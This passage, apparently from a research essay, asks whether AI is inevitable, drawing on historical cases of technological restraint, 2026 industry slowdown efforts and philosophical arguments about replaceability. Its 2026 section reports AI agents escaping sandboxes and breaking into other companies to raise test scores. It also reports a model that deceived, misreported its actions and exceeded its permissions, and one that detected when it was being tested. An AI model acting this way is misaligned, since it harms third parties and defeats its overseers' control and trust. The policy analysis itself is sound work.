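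Kennedy's forecast may also have helped to prevent what it predicted. The two superpowers expected many new nuclear states and started serious negotiations in 1965. A reasonable forecast of what will happen if nobody acts can turn out wrong because people act on it.

The restraint may not last. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in May was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Several European countries, including Germany, want nuclear arrangements with France and Britain to supplement the American ones. They are seeking more protection from allies rather than their own bombs, as one would expect if such protection made restraint possible by substituting for those bombs.

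### Large benefits that nobody captured

The three cases that AI Impacts investigated involve a lot of money. Geoengineering might be worth $1–10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1–10 billion. Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, which AI Impacts estimates would have saved many thousands of lives and been worth billions or trillions of dollars. Yet researchers ran the first covid challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the ordinary way.

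AI Impacts gives a plausible reason for that delay. The boards that approve medical research take the blame if a volunteer dies, but hardly anyone blames them for a vaccine that arrives late. A drug company that ignored the boards might have lost its standing in medicine altogether.

The group's main doubt about its own cases is that a technology can be worth trillions to the world but much less to anyone who could use it. An earlier vaccine would have saved lives everywhere, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from it. If so, we can learn little from these cases about what happens when one company or country can keep most of the gain. The rule by Barnett and his co-authors also requires the advantage to go to "those who adopt it".

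This doubt is less convincing for geoengineering. At the lowest estimate of the benefits and the highest estimate of the cost, $10 billion, a country that received only 1% of the benefits would recover the whole cost. If the estimates are roughly right, a large country could therefore gain by acting alone. AI Impacts isn't surprised that nobody has done so, since the particles would take effect within months or years and the damage from warming is still fairly low. But that doesn't explain why there has been so little research. Climate scientists treated the subject as taboo for decades. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. Opponents have still stopped even small outdoor experiments, partly by arguing that nobody has shown the method to be safe.

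Nuclear power is a more ordinary case. Italy banned it, Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants, and American safety rules made new plants about ten times as expensive, according to AI Impacts. France kept building them. Coal and gas could replace nuclear power, so these decisions are consistent with the rule. Still, AI Impacts estimates that switching from coal to nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year.

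The history of nuclear power also shows that restraint can shrink the advantage people are giving up. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of building more by a constant fraction, as is usual for new technologies. Then regulation and protest reduced the number of new plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn. If each doubling cut costs by 20%, to use an invented figure, a plant would cost 33% of the original price after five doublings but 80% after one. Someone who compares nuclear power with its rivals after decades of restraint may conclude that it never offered much, even though it is expensive partly because of that restraint.

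### Copying a program and copying a person

Barnett and his co-authors include human cloning and encryption in their own list. Cloning is a weak test because its advantages would come so slowly that a government banning it gives up almost nothing in the meantime.

Encryption is the clearest failure of restraint in the table. The US government classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which had a built-in way for officials to read messages. These efforts collapsed within five years. Encryption offered an immediate advantage, as the rule requires, but anyone could also copy the software in secret, and we can't tell from this case which mattered more. Comparison with nuclear weapons suggests that ease of copying matters a lot, since they offered governments a far greater advantage but spread far more slowly. The rule accounts for how much people want a technology,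 but not for how hard it is to make or hide.

### Japan kept its guns

People often cite Japan as the one country that gave up an advanced weapon. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Allan Dafoe said that the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the technology.

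Japanese historians reject the story that Japan gave up guns, as Enomoto explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018). The 1588 order to disarm villagers was mainly about who could carry swords in public, which marked a person's class. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops from boar and deer, and often had more of them than the warriors did. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned over 1,000 guns, while its warriors owned 200. In one mountain district, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns rose to 586 by 1836.

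In Japan, the restraint was in how people used guns. The shogunate threatened to severely punish villages that used weapons in disputes over land or water. Lords and protesting villagers also had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other. The Amakusa uprising of 1637–38 was a rare exception. Afterward, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639.

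Japan's shoguns seem to have held back firearms technology. MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a Japanese government text, describes tight restrictions on making and owning firearms, although gunsmiths kept supplying the shogunate. According to Samurai Archives, matchlocks remained the standard gun and changed little. Historians disagree about the reason. Alexander Astroth, quoted in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (2021), argues that the shogunate deliberately ended innovation, and that peace had not simply made guns irrelevant. He also claims that manufacturing ceased, which is hard to reconcile with gunsmiths still supplying the shogunate.

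The Japanese whom Commodore Perry met had guns and cannon but no steam warships, which nobody had possessed when the shoguns came to power. His arrival therefore has a different meaning from the one people usually give it. On 8 July 1853, two coal-burning steamships towed two sloops into the harbour at Uraga, near the capital, as MIT Visualizing Cultures describes. Perry came back with a larger force the next year and got a treaty on 31 March 1854 that opened two ports to American ships (Naval History and Heritage Command, *Commodore Matthew C. Perry and the Opening of Japan*).

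The case still supports Dafoe's broader point that a country can fall behind only while its rivals leave it alone. But it isn't an example of a society giving up a powerful weapon, so it can't show that such a choice is possible or that it is bound to fail.

### Could any case break the rule?

Only two of the seven technologies, nuclear weapons and strong encryption, clearly meet the rule's conditions, and somebody developed and kept both. The other five had a substitute, a slow payoff or benefits that the user couldn't keep, so the rule doesn't apply to them. Two cases are weak evidence for the rule. If attempts to stop a technology failed half the time for reasons unrelated to its advantages, two attempts would both fail a quarter of the time.

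Drago argues that no case could count against the rule because, as he reads them, Barnett and his co-authors judge a technology's usefulness by whether people developed it, and so call any undeveloped technology unimportant. He also complains that they narrowed their claim halfway through, but narrowing a claim is not in itself a fault, and the narrower version is more plausible.

The charge of circularity is partly right. Two of the conditions can be checked without knowing what happened later. Engineers can compare the power of a nuclear bomb with that of ordinary explosives, and economists can compare the price of nuclear electricity with that of coal. But the rule doesn't define how large an advantage must be to count as overwhelming, how soon counts as quick, or how long restraint must last to count as successful. Barnett and his co-authors accept that delay may be possible, so without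 a time limit they can describe any period of restraint as a delay.

Drago's own counterexample is renewable energy, which shows that a technology without a good substitute today may have one in twenty years because people decided to create it. This usefully corrects the rule, which treats substitutes as something a society either has or lacks. But it doesn't disprove the rule, because countries kept burning huge amounts of coal while the alternatives were expensive.

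Healey's 1960 remark was a testable version of the rule because it specified which countries he meant (those with the physical ability) and what they would do (build the bomb). Sweden, Japan and others later proved the prediction wrong. Historians could test the rule in a similar way, using only what people believed at the time. They would collect technologies that military planners or investors expected to bring a decisive advantage within, say, ten years, with no alternative at less than twice the cost, and that at least two rival states could build. They would then check how many of these nobody had built 30 years later. One clear case would show that the rule has exceptions, and if a third of the technologies were still unbuilt, the rule would be a poor guide to AI.

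Nobody has done this, but Maas's list includes some possible cases. Death dust is an interesting candidate because three rival powers abandoned it even after an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. But all three had nuclear weapons, which did more damage. The same objection applies to Teller's enormous bomb, since smaller ones could already destroy any city. The missile defences that the United States planned to put in space had no obvious substitute, but it is doubtful that they would have worked. These objections are reasonable, but they are the kind that Drago complains about.

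### Which cases does AI resemble?

AI's rewards are more like those of nuclear weapons or encryption than those of geoengineering, because a company that builds a better model can charge for it and a government can use it against rivals. AI Impacts noted that the sums people had forgone in its three cases were much larger than the roughly $100 billion a year then being invested in AI. Investment is now approaching $1 trillion a year, which makes that comparison much less reassuring.

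Maas identifies several conditions that have helped a country or organisation decide alone to stop developing a technology: development was long and uncertain with nothing to sell along the way, one institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. AI companies have products to sell at every stage of development, and several of them control the work. Public dislike of AI is growing, but so far people keep using the products.

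The number of groups that can build AI depends on the kind of AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons because dozens of firms and many countries develop it, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that AI is mostly commercial and harder to keep from others. Both are right about existing models, which people can copy as easily as encryption software. But only about three companies are at or near the frontier, fewer than the number of countries that had nuclear weapons in 1963. Robichaud suggests that controls on computing power could work like those on enriched uranium and plutonium, since large chip clusters are expensive and outsiders can locate them.

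A half-built nuclear plant is easy to recognise, but AI Impacts notes that it may be hard to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine. Inspectors could count data centres from satellite images, but to learn what one is doing they would need access to its chips or the company's records, which requires more cooperation.

AI may allow far less room for failure than nuclear technology does. Controls on nuclear weapons count as a success, even though nine countries have the bomb, because nobody has used one in war since 1945. The risk from nuclear power grows in proportion to its use, so two power stations are roughly twice as risky as one. But if a single superintelligent system could endanger everyone, as some researchers fear, an agreement that stopped all but one developer would have failed. The nuclear record is more reassuring for people who expect the dangers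 of AI to grow gradually with its use.

Robichaud takes encouragement from how weak the nuclear rules were at first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first bomb, and the controls became strict only after India's test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. Governments that start with a weak agreement on AI could similarly strengthen it after an accident or a near miss. But if powerful AI is only a few years away, as Amodei expects, they will have to do so several times faster.

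## What happened when companies and governments tried to slow AI in 2026?

In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies began asking for restraint, which makes the year a useful test of the investment claim. If rivalry is as strong as that claim assumes, each company should give up little until its rivals give up as much.

### The letter and the essay

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They had then broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

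A week later, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and about three quarters of the signers worked at Anthropic or OpenAI. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and Khan note in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that both companies endorsed the letter.

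The signers wanted these tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Signing did not require anyone to slow down, so the letter is poor evidence of what the companies would give up.

By early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no company had made enough progress on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and monitoring to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his hope that voluntary slowdowns would become "commonplace".

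On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that was just as badly aligned but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Other companies besides OpenAI had the same problem. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from Google, Meta and Anthropic. Anthropic found three after reviewing 141,000 of its own test runs.

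Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check what the other is doing.

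Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. That step makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't slow AI. The other two steps could slow it, but they need other companies or governments to take part. We would expect this pattern if the investment claim is true, although a company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would probably start with the same step.

The essay also explains why Amodei did not want a slowdown in 2023, when others were calling for a pause. The models of that time couldn't act on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so he thought studying them for alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do show these problems, and he believed that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

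### What rivals and governments said

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", Outlook India reports. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) describes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as more cautious in his support. Outlook India adds that the company itself did not endorse a slowdown.

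The plan needed help from the US and Chinese governments, and both were hostile. President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*. Trump also called it a conspiracy, according to the hosts of ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. In China, the state-run *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global decisions about the technology. Alberto also reports, second-hand, that Xi Jinping dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook".

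The *Global Times* had some basis for its suspicion. Amodei wanted the United States and China to coordinate on safety, but he also wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips and to make the democracies' lead as large as possible. China was therefore being asked to cooperate with a plan intended partly to keep it behind. It might still gain from a deal that lowered the risk of disaster, but these terms were an unpromising first offer.

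On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, which quotes the accord at length, each company agreed to:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, and stop them from breaking into other systems
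- have an internal team check that these controls work
- bring in an outside auditor or evaluator
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of the process

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't set a common testing method or name an auditor for all the companies. The text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law later.

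None of the four commitments limits how fast a company can develop AI. Like Amodei's first step, the accord calls for outside evaluators, but it contains nothing like the limits in his second. A president who opposed slowing down could therefore sign it without contradicting himself. At the same event, Trump said the contest with China would have "a winner and a loser".

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that the two countries should keep AI under human control. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help build the confidence that a later agreement would need, but it wouldn't require either country to slow down.

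### How far Amodei changed his mind

In January, Amodei described even a substantial slowdown as untenable. In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. By September, Amodei thought a slowdown was necessary, and on 30 November he published a second essay outlining possible legislation.

Amodei (2026) still rejects stopping or pausing AI development, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

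Only the first of these reasons is about competition, so the other two would still apply if every country agreed to stop. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone, and suspects that he wouldn't. If that suspicion is right, AI looks inevitable partly because some of the people who would have to carry out a pause don't want one, which makes a pause harder to arrange.

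The reasons Amodei gave in January, including close rivals and the lack of any way to enforce a halt, still applied in November. He explained the change by saying that the danger had become more immediate and extra time more useful.

Some readers saw the September essay less charitably, as marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. Alberto mentions this view but thinks Amodei is mostly honest, and Outlook India found no evidence that he timed the essay for the sale. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a better version of the criticism. He accepts that Amodei is worried but observes that he was not worried enough to delay the share sale, and concludes that we can't rely on the industry to restrain itself.

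Another possibility is that Anthropic had less to fear from China. A commenter on a LessWrong post about the November essay suggests that Chinese companies were falling behind because Anthropic and OpenAI had made their models harder to distil. This explanation fits the investment claim well, because a company with a more secure lead can more safely ease off. It also implies that Anthropic would speed up again if Chinese companies caught up. We can't yet tell how much this mattered, since the Chinese companies' difficulties and the break-ins came at about the same time.

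### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei accepts that the democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because he expects Chinese projects to overtake them if they slow by more. He hopes to gain a year or two, but he writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Unless China slows down too, even using the whole American lead would gain a year at best, the shortest delay he hopes for.

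If American AI companies slowed down, Chinese companies might slow down too, even without agreeing to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six to seven, if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work. The larger figure is based on computing power. The top American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies make up roughly half of that through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. They would lose some of this help if American companies produced fewer new models.

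The article concludes that a slowdown would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it, so the United States might not need an agreement with China before regulating its own companies. Its estimate of how much China gains by following American work is weak because it relies on scarce evidence, such as experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model. If Chinese companies depend less on American work than the article estimates, they would catch up sooner.

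A large lead may not make politicians feel safe, either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a bigger lead was always better. If so, the competitive pressure never eases, however far behind the competitor is.

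The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, objects that the plan would slow AI too little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, so companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate with China. Much of the disagreement with Amodei is about how long safety research will take. The American lead might nearly cover one more year of research, but ten years would require an agreement with China.

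### What the companies held back

OpenAI stopped work more than once. On 20 September, an agent in training that was meant to work offline got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

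Eight days later, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report its actions accurately, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

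OpenAI gave up a product launch, a real sacrifice when competitors are releasing new models every few weeks. But it kept working on the underlying model, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* explains, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, and many of the harms would have fallen on its own customers. Giving up the launch therefore hardly counts as restraint by AI Impacts' strict definition.

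OpenAI was less cautious with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that the model was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that they were testing it, and they told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. The company's safety rules also follow the reasoning behind the investment claim. Since 2025, Rodriguez notes, they have allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

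Anthropic's main step was to delay pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge body of text. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) from theft and to improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also says that no incident prompted it.

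Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when its security is good enough. The company had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its October filing for the share sale. It kept releasing products in the meantime, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Its shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may not have been the reason.

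The filing is also the best evidence that the delay was real because, as Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. It is harder to know what Anthropic would have done without the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway.

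An earlier decision may have set Anthropic back more. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If so, a company can make a large sacrifice on its own, at least when it is ahead.

### Why six weeks may amount to three days

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The forecasters added the delay to their computer model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, then measured how much later each milestone arrived. They report the median because the results vary widely with the assumptions. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

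The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff and its AI systems can keep looking for better methods while the pretraining run waits, and the run can use whatever they find when it starts in January. Pretraining also takes up much less of a company's computing power than it used to. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute will have fallen from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026.

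As a rough check, if Anthropic left that 7% of its compute idle for 42 days, it would lose 0.07 × 42, or about 2.9 days' worth of computing. The AI Futures Project made its estimate differently, and the close match may be luck. Anthropic could lose less by using the chips for something else, or more if later research has to wait for the new model.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that AI-driven research contributes most to progress. If progress still came mainly from larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the years up to 2023, the delay to Anthropic's own progress would be closer to the full six weeks. Even then, the date when the first company reaches a dangerous capability might hardly change, because OpenAI and Google did not delay their own models to match.

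Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence. In that model, they have a larger effect than delaying a single system, because they apply to every new one. The table combines these results with Lifland's.

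| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays are fairly short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Even a 60-day legal requirement might cause a delay of only 126 days, about a third of a year, which is well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The 14-day figures assume that the wait stays in place throughout the period in which AI automates its own development, but Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment.

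### What only a binding rule could test

Some companies slowed down on their own in 2026, giving up product launches and weeks of training. This counts against the strongest form of the investment claim, that no company will ever wait while its rivals continue. But none of these measures capped a company's research spending, and METR found that progress at Anthropic had still sped up. The evidence so far fits a weaker form of the claim, that no company will wait alone for long enough to matter much. That evidence covers only a short period, though, and only companies that were already ahead.

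Voluntary monitoring has had a similar problem. thezvi reports that the companies have not given outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets. Amodei had compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can seriously penalize banks that ignore them.

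Some people at the companies want a joint limit. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree not to train models beyond a certain score for predicting text until they can understand and monitor AI better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that this would help but warns that a developer could game the score. A model can also improve without predicting text any better. A developer that suspects its rivals of exploiting these gaps has a reason to do the same, so someone would still need to enforce the agreement.

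No government has tried to enforce such a limit on the leading companies. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could require them to slow down today, with little preparation. Trump's refusal shows that this president didn't want to, but it isn't evidence of whether companies would obey such a rule or evade it. ChinaTalk's prediction is also untested, since nobody has seen how quickly Chinese companies would advance if the American ones had to hold back. The binding limit that Washington did impose that autumn, a rule on renting out advanced chips, was aimed at Chinese companies.

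The Congress that takes office in January 2027 could change this. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House of Representatives, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, which Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

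## If AI is coming anyway, is there reason to build it sooner?

The executives who called for a slower pace in 2026 thought it still mattered when advanced AI arrived. Barnett and colleagues agree, but they want it to come sooner. They argue that nobody can prevent full automation and conclude that people should speed it up. Their essay ends with a notice recruiting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable".

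The inevitability of AI isn't in itself a reason to build it sooner, because an outcome can be certain while its date, form and makers are still open. Everyone may agree that a condemned building will come down, but it still matters whether the tenants have left, how the crew demolishes it, and whether the crew is competent. Drago points out that Mechanize is itself trying to change the order of events by automating jobs before anyone has built competitive tools to help people keep them.

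People who argue from "it will happen" to "build it sooner" need a further argument. They commonly say that their own part makes no difference, that careful developers should build it first, or that too much would be lost by waiting.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examines this excuse by imagining a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Glover observes that a hired killer or a guard at a gas chamber could say the same. Most people wouldn't accept the excuse from them, but anyone who judges actions only by their consequences will find it hard to say why.

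"AI is coming anyway" is an excuse for building it only if the work would go just as fast and turn out just as well without you. A researcher can affect when AI arrives even if it will arrive without them.

Glover distinguishes making no difference from making a very small one. In his example, 100 bandits each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that when harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a share of it.

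An invention can also arrive slightly earlier or later. If 1,000 researchers together bring a dangerous system forward by a year, each brings it forward by nearly nine hours on average.

Other outcomes are all or nothing, like an election. Kagan (2011) describes cases in which the result is bad if enough people act, although no single act seems to change it. A common answer is to count the small chance that one act does change the result. If one resignation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting a project back by a year, the expected delay is again nearly nine hours.

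Whether a researcher is replaceable depends on whether jobs or good researchers are scarce. If jobs are scarce, someone who turns one down is replaced by the next applicant, and the only effect is the difference in skill between the two. If good researchers are scarce, the company has to leave the post empty or hire from a competitor, and either way the field is one person short. Drago thinks researchers are scarce. He cites Meta's offer of a billion dollars to one researcher, who refused it and accepted only after Meta reportedly added $500 million. No company would pay that if the next candidate were nearly as good, but this is evidence about a few top researchers, not the average engineer.

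Drago also asks why anyone would need to recruit for something inevitable. He compares Mechanize to Marx, who called the workers' revolution a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to incite it. Barnett and his co-authors can reply that the outcome is fixed but the timing isn't, so a recruit could still bring it forward. That is a good reply, but it means engineers who join can't claim that their own work makes no difference. If they take credit for helping cures arrive sooner, they must also accept some responsibility for any harm that arrives sooner.

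A popular response to the chemist is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, rejects it. A full description of the chemist's act includes that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job, and if everyone in exactly that position accepted, the result would be no worse. Ignoring what others will do can also be disastrous, since a country that disarmed because universal disarmament would be good might be destroyed by a rival that kept its weapons. AI companies give much the same reason for not stopping development on their own.

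Glover puts more weight on side effects. A chemist who refuses weapons work can do something useful instead and can campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. The refusal also makes the work slightly less respectable among colleagues. Some side effects reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it, and Glover calls these "spirals". A spiral could run in either direction at an AI company. Each researcher who joins because the work will go ahead anyway makes it a little more likely to go ahead, and each one who leaves may make it easier for the next to leave.

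Side effects don't always defeat the excuse. Glover accepts that taking the job may be right if the chemist is obscure, has a large family to support and can't find other work. He prefers this conclusion to the principle he takes from Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may come into the world but not through me.

Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, gave more weight to a person's own role. In his example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free the other nineteen if a visitor shoots one. Williams thought it was not obvious that the visitor should accept. Glover answers that other people may die so that the visitor can avoid killing someone himself.

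Another objection is about fairness. Glover thinks it is unfair to let others push a car for you, because they have to push harder, but not unfair to skip an election that your side will win anyway. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of class notes on his paper, replies that unfairness can be wrong even when it burdens nobody. On that view, a company that kept training while its rivals held back would act wrongly even if its work changed nothing.

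Even when the excuse succeeds, it shows only that joining in is no worse than staying out. It gives nobody a reason to hurry.

### Should careful developers get there first?

A better argument is that a developer who held back would be replaced by a worse one. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the company wants its models to have, calls the company's decision to build a technology it considers dangerous a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have developers focused on safety at the frontier than leave the frontier to others.

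This argument depends on AI being inevitable, and in particular on the investment claim that someone else will pay for the work. If nobody else would build powerful AI, or if others would take decades longer, a careful developer would be creating the danger it hopes to reduce. Anthropic states the premise as an "if", but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been less tentative. Quartz quotes his January essay, which describes a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable".

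Even if the premise is true, a careful company can make disaster more likely by entering the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 20% if a careless developer builds AI first and 10% if a careful one does. If a careful company enters and has a one in three chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 16.7% (⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × 20). But a new competitor also gives the others a reason to rush. If that adds more than 3.3 percentage points to every developer's risk, the overall risk is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

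Nobody has measured either effect. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, extra teams tend to raise the risk, but the model leaves out any good influence one team has on the others. Anthropic says its commercial success gives it more influence over policy and industry norms, and OpenAI agreed to admit outside evaluators after Anthropic promised to. Glover's point about respectability counts against the bet, because people known for their caution make the work look more acceptable when they join it.

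Borretti worries in *On Inevitability* that believing superintelligence is inevitable stops people from considering alternatives. Executives who believe it conclude that they must build it first and build it well. Safety researchers who share this belief look for a safe way to build superintelligence, and never ask whether one exists or whether they should campaign to stop it from being built.

The argument also supports keeping up with careless rivals more than it supports speed. A careful company that is already ahead does little for safety by going faster, unless it later uses the extra lead to take precautions.

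### What a year's delay is worth

The argument for building AI because of its benefits doesn't depend on AI being inevitable. If AI would cure most diseases, that is a reason to build it even if nobody else ever would. Inevitability weakens the argument, because if AI is coming anyway, so are the cures, and building it sooner would only make them available some years earlier.

Barnett and his co-authors overlook this when they argue for haste by saying that longer lives and abundance would far outweigh the downsides of full automation. On their own premise, both the benefits and the downsides will come eventually, so they need to compare automation now with automation later, when people may know better how to handle it.

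A simple example shows how to make that comparison. Let a good future be worth 100 and losing everything be worth 0. Then, roughly:

*Gain from a year's delay = 100 × (fall in the chance of losing everything) − (benefits lost during the year)*

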